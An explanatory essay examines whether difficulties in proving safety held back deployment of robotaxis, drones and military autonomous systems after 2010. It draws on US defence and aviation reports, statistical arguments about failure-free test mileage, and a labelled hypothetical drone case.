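# Did assurance bottlenecks limit the deployment of autonomous systems after 2010?

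## What assurance is and how to tell whether it held deployment back

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task for some period without a person directing each action. Examples include a robotaxi that carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, a drone that inspects a power line while its operator sits in an office, and a loitering munition, which is a weapon that flies over an area searching for a target and destroys itself when it strikes. Engineers have built many such machines since 2010, but some kinds came into everyday use later than forecasters expected. A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles in June 2026, a decade after early predictions of widespread automated driving came to nothing (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

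One explanation for such delays is that nobody could show that the machines were safe. US defence and research bodies warned of this problem in the early 2010s. To judge whether they were right, one must look at what happened to particular systems and separate a lack of proof of safety from weak engineering, low demand and other obstacles to use.

### The basic terms

The University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, a glossary for work on robot safety, defines autonomy as the capability to make decisions free from human control. A kettle that switches itself off is automatic, while a car that must decide whether a shape is a person or a lamp-post is autonomous. According to the glossary, the line between the two is not sharp, but "autonomous" is expected to be used where the surroundings are open, the options are very many and the situation is uncertain. These conditions also make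 a machine hard to assure.

York defines assurance as "justified confidence in a property". For a car, the property might be that it stops for pedestrians, and the justification might be several thousand recorded approaches to crossings. According to the UK government's *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, assurance gives confidence that unexpected situations are unlikely to cause harm, but does not guarantee that they won't.

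Much of that confidence comes from verification and validation (V&V). Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification fits the real need. If a drone's specification requires it to detect other aircraft at two kilometres, verification checks whether it does, and validation checks whether two kilometres leaves time to turn away from a fast helicopter. Definitions of validation vary a little. York applies it to the specification, while the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) applies it to the planned or delivered system, which testers assess against the operational need in the most realistic setting they can arrange.

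Certification is a formal decision by an authority that a system meets the requirements for use. An aviation agency makes such a decision when it permits a type of drone to fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the operator cannot see the aircraft. European authorities test and approve a car model before anyone may sell it, whereas American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Where no outside authority decides, the developer's own decision to release the system takes the place of certification, and the people who demand proof may be its own safety staff.

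Any such decision covers an operating domain, which is the set of places, conditions and tasks in which the system may work. A robotaxi's domain might be one city, on roads with speed limits below 45 miles an hour, in any weather but snow. Evidence from one domain carries over poorly to another, and regulators take this into account. Under the rules California adopted in 2026, a manufacturer needs a permit modification for any of seven kinds of change, including changes to the level of automation and the days of operation. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that a modification triggers additional test mileage.

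Developers increasingly gather their evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a drone maker might claim that its drone will not hit another aircraft. That claim rests on narrower claims about detect and avoid, the drone's ability to notice other aircraft and keep clear of them. Each of these rests on flight records or on a run-time monitor, a simple component that takes over when the complex one leaves safe limits. A safety case is central to the UN rules of June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A safety case does not by itself settle how safe is safe enough. UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles, sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk, according to its publisher, Underwriters Laboratories,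 so someone else has to decide what is acceptable.

### Four situations that look alike from outside

A machine that works in demonstrations but is still not in general use may be in any of four situations. People who blame "safety rules" for the delay often don't distinguish between them.

In the first, which I̶t̶ is useful to name *missing proof*, the system is safe enough but nobody can show it.

 

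Suppose a driverless car would injure people half as often as human drivers do, but its maker has not driven it enough miles to rule out a rate twice that of human drivers. York calls a specific uncertainty like this, which comes from a lack of knowledge, an assurance deficit. The maker can close it with more testing or better methods of analysis.

*Slow approval* means that the evidence exists but the decision takes a long time. The British engineering firm HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) separates gathering safety evidence before an application from the two formal decisions that follow, one on the vehicle and one on the vehicle in its expected surroundings. Delay after a complete application therefore suggests slow approval, whereas earlier delay suggests missing proof. Approval can also be slow because the authority has no procedure for granting it. The UN rules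 took roughly ten years to finalise, by Sidley's count, and until April 2026 California barred autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more from its roads, regardless of their test records.

With *failed tests*, the evidence already shows that the system has a fault. For example, a drone might drift off course whenever it loses its satellite signal, and engineers would have to fix it. Dropping the demand for proof would allow the drone to fly sooner, but with the fault still in it.

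The remaining situation is *no demand for proof*, and American trucking comes close to it at the federal level. Autonomous trucks already share the road with drivers in nearly 40 states, according to UL Standards & Engagement. The proposed BUILD America 250 Act would create the first federal framework for these trucks and require a safety case. Because that federal requirement does not exist yet, it cannot explain why there are not more autonomous trucks, though states and insurers may ask for evidence in the meantime.

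Assurance is a bottleneck only when a system is good enough to use but isn't deployed because proof is missing or approval is slow. Better methods would supply the proof, and a quicker decision would end the wait. When a system fails its tests, the limit is its capability, and better assurance would at most reveal that sooner. When nobody demands proof, there is no assurance requirement that could be delaying deployment.

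Whether missing proof or failed tests held a system back depends on the safety standard applied. The UN rules require driving at least as good as that of a competent human driver. A car that crashes half as often as such a driver meets that standard, but it fails if the public insists on a tenth as many crashes. Some authorities leave the standard vague. Inside Global Tech points out that California's regulator may revoke a permit over an "unreasonable risk", a term its rules do not define. Anyone who alleges a bottleneck therefore has to say which standard the system would have met.

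The early forecasts were mainly about missing proof. The U.S. Air Force's *Technology Horizons* argued in 2010 that engineers could build highly autonomous systems but lacked the verification and validation methods to certify them, because such systems can meet far more situations than anyone can test. A larger approval office would not have helped, since developers would have had no adequate proof to submit.

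### Measuring deployment

The California Code of Regulations counts an autonomous vehicle as deployed when members of the public operate it on public roads, or when a company sells it, leases it, carries people or goods in it for a fee, or otherwise offers it commercially outside a testing programme. A companion article defines testing as driving by a manufacturer's employees, contractors or designees to assess and demonstrate the technology. This distinction can be used to date the start of deployment but not to measure its scale, because one paid trip and half a million a week both count as deployment.

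Measuring the size of a deployment requires at least the number of units in use and the hours, miles or trips they complete. These can grow at different rates, as they did at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Waymo announced 500,000 paid rides a week in late March 2026 and still reported "over half a million" on 17 November, according to FutureSearch's *Waymo weekly paid rides Q4 2026*. Its weekly driverless miles rose from about 3.9 million in the second quarter to 6 million by 24 November. Its fleet had more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025, according to Oh's *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*, and about 4,000 in early November 2026, according to the investment researchers Sacra. Stated trips therefore did not grow, while vehicles grew by about a third and miles by about a half, over periods that do not quite match. "Over half a million" is only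 a minimum, so unreported growth in trips probably explains much of the gap.

The other thing to record is the degree of human involvement. The Department of Defense distinguishes systems with a human *in* the loop, such as a remotely piloted vehicle with an operator, from those with a human *on* the loop, such as a fleet of warehouse robots with a supervisor who can shut them down, and those with a human *out of* the loop, which need no human input or oversight. A hundred drones with a hundred pilots are much less autonomous than a hundred drones with five supervisors. A developer who cannot show that a machine is safe alone may still be able to field it with a person watching. The number of machines in use then rises, and the only sign of the assurance bottleneck is that the pilots and safety drivers are never removed.

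### Three checks for a binding constraint

A demand for proof can exist without slowing deployment. A textbook from O'Reilly describes a factory that makes camshafts and gears, whose best production plan uses all the labour and machine time but leaves 1,700 pounds of steel. Labour and machine time are therefore the binding constraints, and more steel would not increase output. Development economists have adapted the idea to ask what holds back a country's growth, and Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, stress that nobody can judge one constraint in isolation from the others. For autonomous systems, the binding constraint is the factor whose removal would have brought deployment forward, when removing the others would not. Three checks help to find it.

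One test is whether deployment came sooner where authorities demanded less proof. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that California, home to several developers of autonomous trucks, lost considerable ground to Texas and Arizona, which already had rules for testing and deployment. This is consistent with rules having mattered, but it is weaker evidence about demands for proof, because the obstacle in California was a ban and because places also differ in weather, roads and customers. Firms may also move the same trucks to the more permissive state, which would hardly change the national total.

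A second comparison is between deployment before and after an authority relaxed a requirement. California lifted its ban on heavy autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, but California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also sets out new requirements for a safety case and 500,000 test miles in each of two phases. Twenty trucks that each cover 100,000 miles a year would need six months to drive the full million miles. They would need less time if they could count miles driven elsewhere, since Covington puts the share required in California at 200,000. Any jump in deployment can therefore come well after the rules change. A jump can also be misleading evidence, because authorities tend to relax requirements once the machines have improved, and the improvement itself could have increased deployment.

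The last check is whether finished systems were waiting for approval. Machines in storage with complete applications under review are direct evidence of slow approval. Finding none does not rule out an assurance bottleneck, because a firm that expects a refusal may never build the machines.

All three checks concern only the pace of deployment. One needs the system's safety record to establish that it was good enough to use.

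### The checks on an invented case

Suppose a firm finishes a drone in January 2020 that carries blood samples between hospitals. Two countries, Northland and Southland, have similar hospitals, weather and air traffic. Northland requires 50,000 hours of test flights before commercial service and allows at most one serious accident per 100,000 hours. Southland requires only registration. The firm starts service in Southland in mid-2020 with 200 drones. In Northland it flies ten test drones for 1,000 hours a year each, so the tests would take five years. In January 2023, when the firm has flown 30,000 hours, Northland cuts the requirement to 25,000.

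| Number of drones | December 2022 | July 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In service, Northland | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Finished but idle, Northland | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| In service, Southland | 200 | 210 | 230 |

Deployment came two and a half years sooner in Southland, where the authority required less. Northland went from 0 to 80 deployed drones within six months of cutting its requirement, while Southland's fleet grew by only 5%, so a general rise in demand cannot explain the jump. Before the cut, 80 finished drones had been in storage. The requirement was the binding constraint on deployment until January 2023, and relaxing it brought service forward by about two years.

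The remaining evidence is the safety record. Southland's 200 drones each fly 2,000 hours a year, for a total of one million hours by the end of 2022. If they had two serious accidents in that time, when Northland's limit would have allowed ten, then the drone was good enough by Northland's own standard and only the proof was missing, which makes this an assurance bottleneck.

By December 2024 another 40 drones stand idle because the hospitals have built landing pads for only 80. Cutting the required test hours further would put none of these drones into service. The shortage of landing pads now limits deployment, although the test requirement is still in force.

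In an alternative history, the firm uses 50 test drones, completes its 50,000 hours by December 2020, files a full safety case in January 2021 and hears nothing until January 2023. The first column of the table stays the same, and only the application date distinguishes this case from the original one. But here the cause is slow approval, and the remedy would have been more examiners.

In another version of the example, the dates stay the same but Southland's drones have 40 serious accidents instead of two, or one per 25,000 hours, which is four times Northland's limit. Southland still deploys first, Northland's fleet jumps after the cut, and the 80 drones are in storage beforehand, so all three checks still indicate that the requirement held deployment back. But the drone was not fit for use, and Northland's rule had held back a dangerous aircraft until 2023.

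## What defence and research bodies predicted between 2010 and 2016

Applying these checks to the warnings of the early 2010s first requires knowing what those warnings claimed. Four documents matter most. The US Air Force published one in 2010, and the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, published two, in 2012 and 2016. The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, published one on civil aviation in 2014. Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017) quote all four in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* in support of a single research problem, how to justify trust in a machine that makes its own decisions. However, the four documents differ considerably on what was delaying deployment.

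### The Air Force's argument in 2010

*Technology Horizons* was the seventh in a series of large studies that the U.S. Air Force had carried out roughly once a decade since 1945 to decide which research to fund. Werner Dahm, then the service's chief scientist, led it over nine months in 2009 and 2010. Its main theme was autonomy, which was attractive partly because machines that need fewer operators reduce staff costs, and these were taking up a growing share of the budget. Dahm also wanted systems that could act faster than any human, for example against attacks on computer networks.

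Dahm argued that engineers could build autonomous systems that they could not certify. A simple autopilot responds to a few measurements in ways its designers fixed in advance. A highly autonomous aircraft takes in many more, combines them and adapts its behaviour as conditions change. He called this a "near-infinite state" system. Suppose an aircraft acts on 20 readings, such as airspeed, fuel and distance to the nearest aircraft, and each can take ten values. There are then 10²⁰ possible combinations, and a simulator checking a million every second would need about three million years to test them all. If the aircraft's behaviour also depends on the previous set of readings, the number of cases rises to 10⁴⁰.

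Dahm wrote that testers cannot cover more than "an insignificantly small fraction" of these cases. He therefore concluded that the methods of 2010 could not verify such systems, and that nobody could certify them for anything beyond "comparatively trivial applications".

Dahm also warned that an adversary might field highly autonomous systems without verifying them. Because these systems are much easier to build than to verify, such an adversary would avoid most of the work and have capabilities that the Air Force was denying itself. To prevent this, he wanted the Air Force to lead research into new verification and validation methods. He wanted autonomy mainly for planning, logistics, flight control and network defence, and expected humans to keep control of strike decisions for the foreseeable future.

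Authorities certify ordinary flight software even though it, too, can receive more combinations of inputs than anyone can test, so the number of possible inputs does not by itself make a system impossible to certify. Lyons and colleagues describe the practices that make this possible. Programmers follow strict rules, such as the Joint Strike Fighter coding standards, which forbid recursion (a routine calling itself). Testers check each component in isolation before they test the assembled system. Safety regulations imply that critical software must always give the same output for the same input. Certifiers count on a human pilot to deal with whatever goes wrong in untested conditions.

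Software that learns in flight changes its own parameters, so the same input may later produce a different output. An unsupervised aircraft also has no pilot to take over. Dahm's conclusion depends on these two facts as well as on the number of states. Developers could therefore work around the problem by stopping the software from learning after release or by keeping a person in charge, options that Dahm did not discuss at length.

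### How a study that is not a forecast can be wrong

Dahm presented *Technology Horizons* as an assessment of what was technically achievable, and wrote that it was "neither a prediction of the future nor a forecast". He thought forecasters tend to overestimate the pace of progress and to miss small events that turn out to be decisive. His team projected the technology of 2010 forward to 2020 and then asked what the Air Force could field by 2030, assuming that a mature technology takes about ten years to enter service. A shortage of highly autonomous aircraft in 2020, or even in 2026, would therefore not show that he had misjudged what was possible.

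Dahm called the lack of methods for establishing trust the "single greatest technical barrier" to the benefits of autonomy in the near to medium term. This was a claim about causes, and it could be wrong even though it did not forecast whether anyone would remove the barrier. It would be wrong if authorities certified highly autonomous systems by the old methods, or if good new methods arrived and deployment did not follow. If neither the methods nor the systems appeared, the record would fit Dahm's claim, but also many other explanations.

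He thought it reasonable to expect reliable V&V methods within a decade if the Air Force put more research into them, but he also wrote that the underlying theory might take most of a decade or more. He proposed a demonstration for 2017 in which software would take over some or all of the battle management, deployment planning and logistics in a mock-up of an air operations centre. Testers would give it recorded data, some of it corrupted, and compare its decisions with those of human operators. Meanwhile, researchers would develop general methods for estimating how much confidence such a system deserves across all its possible states. This was a goal for the Air Force's researchers, and a failure to meet it might reflect only a lack of funds.

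The phrase "comparatively trivial applications" is also vague, so a defender of the study could call any system trivial once an authority had certified it. A firmer test is whether the system works in open surroundings without continuous supervision.

The Air Force had asked Dahm where to direct its research, and a study with that purpose will tend to find obstacles that research can remove. He accepted that better military purchasing might help new technology reach service, but left proposals for reforming it out of the study. The greatest *technical* barrier may have been a smaller obstacle than the way the Pentagon bought and managed its machines.

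### The Defense Science Board's diagnosis in 2012

Two years later, the Defense Science Board task force report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) examined the use of autonomy across the US military and mainly blamed management for the obstacles it found. It identified the key obstacles as poor design, a lack of coordination between the services' research programmes, and the rush to send unmanned systems to war before anyone had worked out how best to use them or trained the crews properly.

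The task force found that the military was neglecting autonomy that already worked. Some aircraft could take off and land by themselves, fly between preset points and return to base if they lost their radio link, but others lacked these functions. Software that detects faults or plans for emergencies had been shown to work in laboratories but was also underused.

The task force largely used "poor design" to mean brittleness, where a system does well in the situations its designers expected and badly in others. Troops in Iraq and Afghanistan kept finding new uses for their drones, and the services added staff to work around the limitations. The Air Force eventually declared that finding enough people for its unmanned aircraft was its most critical staffing problem. Purchasing made matters worse. Programmes set their milestones around the hardware and treated the software as an afterthought,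 and manufacturers often owned the software, so the government had to go back to them for every improvement. The task force wanted the services to buy the autonomy software separately from the vehicle and to own it. Better V&V would have done little about these problems, though it might have helped with another barrier the co-chairs mentioned, operators' lack of trust that the machines would behave as intended.

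Formal testing had not held these systems back either, because they had skipped it. The task force wrote that no unmanned autonomous system had formally completed operational test and evaluation, the trial under realistic conditions that normally comes before release, before it was fielded. The military needed the systems urgently, so it sent prototypes and in practice required no proof before release. This is weaker evidence about highly autonomous machines, because the early programmes had concentrated on remotely operated vehicles.

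Dahm and the task force could both be right, since they were largely writing about different machines. Bad management may explain why many military drones could not land themselves in 2012, while a lack of proof explains why none planned its own missions. But the order in which these constraints apply matters for predicting deployment, because a method for certifying far more advanced software will not change what a service fields next year if that service has not yet fitted automatic landing.

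### What the Board wanted testers to do

The task force did expect problems with testing later. It thought the test community would need new technology to certify autonomous systems at the end of their development. No autonomous system had yet reached that point in the normal way. New test methods were one of the co-chairs' six recommendations. The others were a better design framework, coordinated research, a better process for setting requirements, open software and closer study of adversaries.

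According to the chapter on testing, testers traditionally follow a script in which they give the system an input, measure its response and compare that with the specification. A machine that may choose its own way to a goal has no single correct response, so the task force wanted testers to judge whether the machine achieves its mission and to let it do so in ways that nobody had specified beforehand. To plan such tests, they would need models that predict the machine's decisions and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. The task force gave the example of Watson, the IBM program that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and attached a confidence level to its answers.

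Test ranges were another obstacle. Safety staff confined an unmanned vehicle to an area based on its scripted path. If it left that path, they often aborted the test, in many cases with an emergency system that damaged or destroyed the vehicle. An autonomous aircraft could therefore be lost because it changed its route as its designers intended. Some ranges had begun to use more flexible rules for long-range missiles, based on the risk to people and property. These rules depend on a good understanding of how a system can fail, and nobody could model autonomous behaviour well enough to apply them widely.

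Dahm was concerned that testers could run only a tiny sample of the possible tests. The task force showed a separate problem, which was that much of even that sample was hard to run. Lyons and colleagues also quote the Board as saying that exhaustive testing is prohibitively expensive and that systems must be proven competent at a mission as well as safe. The Board thus shared Dahm's view of what testing could achieve, but did not treat the limits of testing as the main reason the military used so little autonomy.

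The Defense Science Board also worried about adversaries, but it stressed how cheap the technology had become. More than 50 countries had bought unmanned surveillance aircraft, and undergraduates all over the world were building intelligent robots. Opponents who cared less about rules of engagement or civilian deaths could use small drones to harass troops or attack the American homeland. Any advantage they gained might therefore come from low prices and a greater tolerance of harm, so it would not by itself show that American demands for verification were to blame.

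### Civil aviation in 2014

Civil aviation has no wartime emergency to justify skipping tests, and its failures can kill passengers and bystanders. The National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) covers "increasingly autonomous" systems, which perform more complex tasks for longer periods with much less human intervention. Its committee expected large benefits and saw development accelerating. Nanowerk's *Overcoming barriers to successful use of autonomous unmanned aircraft* (2014) reports that the committee thought civil aviation was on the threshold of potentially revolutionary change.

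The National Research Council said that increasingly autonomous systems faced substantial barriers to entering the national airspace without making it less safe or less efficient. A drone that never hit anything would still fail the efficiency requirement if controllers had to keep a large volume of sky empty around it. Design World reported that the council's committee also thought existing safety principles would not extend easily to highly autonomous aircraft, and that the industry would need new approaches and tools.

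Like Dahm, the National Research Council committee had few concerns about many of the components. It expected other industries to keep paying for advances in computing, digital communications and sensors, and saw no need for aviation to sponsor its own research in those areas.

The committee, however, was more cautious than Dahm about what verification could achieve. It described verification, validation and certification as "necessary but not sufficient" for people to trust advanced systems that adapt or behave unpredictably, in a sentence quoted by Lyons and colleagues. If that is right, deployment could stall even after new verification and validation methods arrived, because airlines, controllers or passengers might remain unconvinced.

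### Trust as the central problem in 2016

The Defense Science Board returned to the subject in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), and this time treated trust as the core issue. By then the US military had more than 11,000 unmanned aircraft, about 40% of all its aircraft, but people still operated the vast majority of its unmanned systems by remote control. The Board judged that progress towards real autonomy was slow.

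Trust in the Board's sense has two parts. Designers must build a system that performs its intended missions reliably. Once the system is in use, people or other machines must be able to detect when it exceeds the limits of its competence, and act when it does. Operators and commanders need this assurance, as do testers, lawmakers and the public.

Several features of autonomous machines make assurance hard to provide. A machine may have different sensors from its human teammates and reach decisions in a very different way. It may fail to detect that it has left the conditions it was designed for. People may be unable to see what it is doing, predict what it will do next, stop it in time or work out afterwards how it reached a decision. The Board cited commercial aviation in the 1990s, when many accidents involving automation happened because the crew and the flight computer were working towards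 different goals. The crew might be trying to stay on the glide path to the runway while the computer was commanding the aircraft to abandon the landing. Certification had not prevented these conflicts, since the airliners were certified.

Too much trust is also dangerous, so the Board wanted people's trust to match what a machine could do. It predicted that without trust, nobody would adopt autonomous systems "except in extreme cases such as missions that cannot otherwise be performed". Testing this prediction requires evidence of trust that is independent of adoption, such as surveys of operators or commanders' orders, because the prediction cannot be proved wrong if use is the only evidence of trust.

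Dahm had hoped for methods that would allow an authority to certify a system, but the Defense Science Board pointed out that software which keeps learning will outgrow its initial V&V, so a certificate based on its earlier behaviour may no longer apply. Such software may also find better answers than its testers had in mind, so they have no fixed list of correct results. The Board therefore proposed testing these systems throughout their lives. Developers would run thousands of simulated scenarios, use real trials to check whether the simulation was accurate at the extremes, and repeat the process after each change. The Pentagon's strict separation between testing during development and testing before release was an obstacle to this. The Board suggested trying the approach on logistics software, since experts can quickly judge whether a plan for filling an order is any good.

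The Board expected private companies to move faster because they can often simplify a machine's surroundings and leave the hard parts of a job to people, and they rarely face an enemy trying to defeat the machine. It thought that cars able to drive themselves in good weather, on motorways and in traffic jams, might be on the road in large numbers by 2017.

### Five claims to check

The four documents contain at least five claims that later events can support or contradict. In the table, "highly autonomous" means able to work in open surroundings without continuous human supervision. Dates need careful interpretation when testing the claim about new verification methods, as they do after a rule change, because the machines may have improved at the same time.

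| Claim in plain terms | Source | What would count as right | What would count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the methods of 2010, authorities could certify only low levels of autonomy. | U.S. Air Force, 2010; the National Research Council made a related point about aircraft in 2014 | The systems that authorities certify by those methods do simple tasks or have a person supervising them. | An authority uses those methods to certify a highly autonomous system for a demanding task. |
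| New verification methods would be what released deployment. | U.S. Air Force, 2010 | Deployment of highly autonomous systems rises once new methods supply accepted evidence, and stays low where such evidence is missing. | Deployment rises without new methods, or stays low after good ones arrive. |
| Adversaries who demand less proof could field more autonomous systems and gain an advantage. | U.S. Air Force, 2010 | Forces that demand less proof field such systems sooner than equally capable forces that demand more, and benefit militarily. | They field them no sooner, or failures cancel out the benefit. |
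| Poor design, uncoordinated research and rushed fielding were the key obstacles to wider military use of autonomy. | Defense Science Board, 2012 | Use spreads when programmes fix these problems, even with the old test methods. | Well-designed and well-run programmes still stall because nobody can test the result. |
| Without trust, people will adopt autonomous systems only for missions that nothing else can perform. | Defense Science Board, 2016 | Commanders and operators leave working systems unused until they have reason to trust them, except on such missions. | They routinely use systems that they say they distrust, although they have alternatives. |

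## Why testing cannot prove safety in advance, and what developers use instead

Testers can estimate how often a machine fails without trying all 10²⁰ combinations of sensor readings, which Dahm rightly said nobody could do. They can run the machine in ordinary use and count its failures, just as a pollster can estimate how a country will vote from a few thousand interviews if the sample is fair. The calculation does not depend on the number of possible situations. Such a test becomes impractically long because the failures people fear most are very rare.

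### How long a failure-free test has to be

Suppose that a car has the same small probability p of a failure on every mile, and that what happens on one mile does not affect the next. Its probability of driving n miles without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn). A dangerous car can therefore pass a short test by luck. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p needs a test so long that a car which does fail at rate p would pass only 5% of the time. For any confidence C, the tester sets e^(−pn) equal to 1 − C and solves for n:

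n = −ln(1 − C) / p

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the test must last three times the average gap between failures at the rate in question. The same formula works for flight hours and single uses of a weapon.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free test at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (American roads in 2013) | about 275 million miles |
| One catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | about 3 billion hours |
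| One failure in 100 uses of an expendable weapon | about 300 trials |

The weapon is easy to test, since a manufacturer that launches ten a day would finish the roughly 300 launches in a month. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) reports that civil aviation treats a failure as "extremely improbable" at a rate of one per billion flight hours. Testing for that rate would take about three billion flight hours, or about 820 years for a thousand aircraft that each flew ten hours a day.

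Cars fall in between. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need five and a half years to cover 275 million miles. During that time the company would earn no fares and could not change the software, because the new version might fail at a different rate. In practice, companies accumulate the miles in commercial service. Waymo reached 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and by then it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week.

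Even a car safer than human drivers would often fail the test of driving 275 million miles without causing a death. A car that killed people half as often as human drivers do would cause 1.5 deaths on average over that distance, and would have only a 22% chance of causing none. A car ten times safer than human drivers would still fail about a quarter of the time. A regulator who insisted on this test would turn away many cars that were safe enough but lacked proof of it.

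### The case against proof by testing

NASA engineers studied this problem for flight software long before robotaxi services existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy of software that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testers running 10,000 copies side by side would still wait an average of 114 years to see one.

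Their calculation treats the software as a black box with a constant chance of failing on each input. Butler and Finelli argued that if that chance varied, the test would only take longer, because testers would have to estimate a separate rate for each point in the flight. The length of the test depends more on how quickly testers can run inputs through the software. A program that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to process it would need only about 1.3 years of testing. Software that plans a day's deliveries might be tested this way, but a flight computer handles ten or more inputs every second, and testers cannot run it much faster than real time.

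Some developers hoped to avoid the long test by repairing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the fall in the failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 repairs, but the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear.

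Other developers turned to redundancy. If three teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote, the system fails only when at least two versions fail together. If each version failed independently once in a million runs, at least two would fail together about three times in a trillion. However, programmers tend to make similar mistakes. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Showing that versions are independent enough for flight would itself take centuries of testing.

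Butler and Finelli wrote that this left engineers "in a terrible bind", because they had to either relax the requirement or give up proving it by experiment. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood similarly called the levels of reliability that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, also accepts that testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

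Authorities nevertheless kept certifying flight software on other grounds, such as coding rules and the presence of a pilot. When testing cannot prove safety, deployment therefore stops only where an authority insists on that kind of proof or where the other grounds are missing.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), published by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied similar reasoning to driverless cars. It is the source of the 275 million mile figure, which it presented as a minimum because the calculation assumes that the car never kills anyone. If the car's death rate were close to that of human drivers, a company would need 8.8 billion miles to measure it to within 20%. If the car were actually 20% safer than human drivers, the company would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it was safer. A hundred cars driving day and night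 at 25 miles an hour would take about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. If the car were only 5% safer, the distance would rise to 215 billion miles.

These results depend on disputable assumptions. Kalra and Paddock assumed that the car and its roads stay the same throughout the test. They also treated the human death rate as known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. It has since stopped falling. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it between 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, and at the 2022 rate of 1.34 the failure-free test shrinks to about 224 million miles. The confidence level makes a larger difference. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, which would reduce the test to 64 million miles at the 2013 death rate, but few regulators would approve a whole car at that level.

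Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty about safety to remain whatever method was used. They therefore recommended pilot schemes in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability, and rules that authorities would revise as evidence came in. They did not conclude that driverless cars should stay off the road until someone had driven the miles needed to prove them safe.

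### Attempts to shorten the test

Peter Bishop of the safety consultancy Adelard replied within days, suggesting that crashes be counted instead of deaths. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016) estimated that about a million miles would then be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. Seat belts and airbags would still keep most crashes from killing anyone. Kalra and Paddock's figures are of the same order, at 1.6 million failure-free miles for reported crashes and 3.9 million for reported injuries.

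But this works only if crashes predict deaths. American drivers caused about 70 reported injuries for every death in 2013. A driverless car might avoid nearly all low-speed collisions and still, on rare occasions, fail to detect a pedestrian at 60 miles an hour. It would then cause far fewer injuries per death, and its low crash rate would be misleading. The human figures are also uncertain, since drivers may leave 60% of crashes unreported. A real car will also have some crashes, and a company would need 65 million miles of driving to show a crash rate 20% lower than that of human drivers, or 161 million to show the same improvement in injuries.

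Even so, counting frequent events has proved the most useful shortcut. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that Kusano and colleagues were able to compare Waymo's injury crashes with human benchmarks after 7.1 million driverless miles. Such comparisons require the operator's mileage, so outsiders can make them only for companies that publish it.

Another reply was that engineers already have some confidence in a car before it goes on the road, from simulation, design checks and simple safety subsystems. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) started from that confidence in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. In the worst case consistent with that belief, there is a 10% chance that it is only about as safe as a human driver. The odds are then nine to one in favour of the safer car.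 To be 95% sure, the engineers need odds of 19 to one, so the test only has to roughly double the odds. A drive of 69 million miles without a death does this, because the safer car would almost always complete it, while a car only as safe as a human driver would do so slightly less than half the time.

Engineers who start out only 10% sure need 476 million miles, more than Kalra and Paddock asked for. The required mileage therefore depends heavily on the engineers' initial confidence, which someone has to justify before the test begins. One of Zhao's co-authors repeated in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message, that strong claims remain hard to prove.

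Changes to the car or its surroundings cancel much of the saving in test miles. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that had completed its 69 million miles and then moved to a second city. It would need another 19 million miles there if the engineers were 99% sure that the new city was no more dangerous, and about 170 million if they were 80% sure. The same arithmetic applies to new versions of the software, which developers update often.

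By 2020 Waymo had driven more than ten billion miles in simulation, compared with some 20 million on real roads. Simulation is good for finding faults because engineers can repeat a dangerous moment thousands of times with small variations. It is weaker as proof of a low death rate, because simulated pedestrians behave as the programmers expect, and the accidents that matter may involve something nobody thought to include. Engineers therefore have to check the simulator against real driving, but they have little real data on the rarest events.

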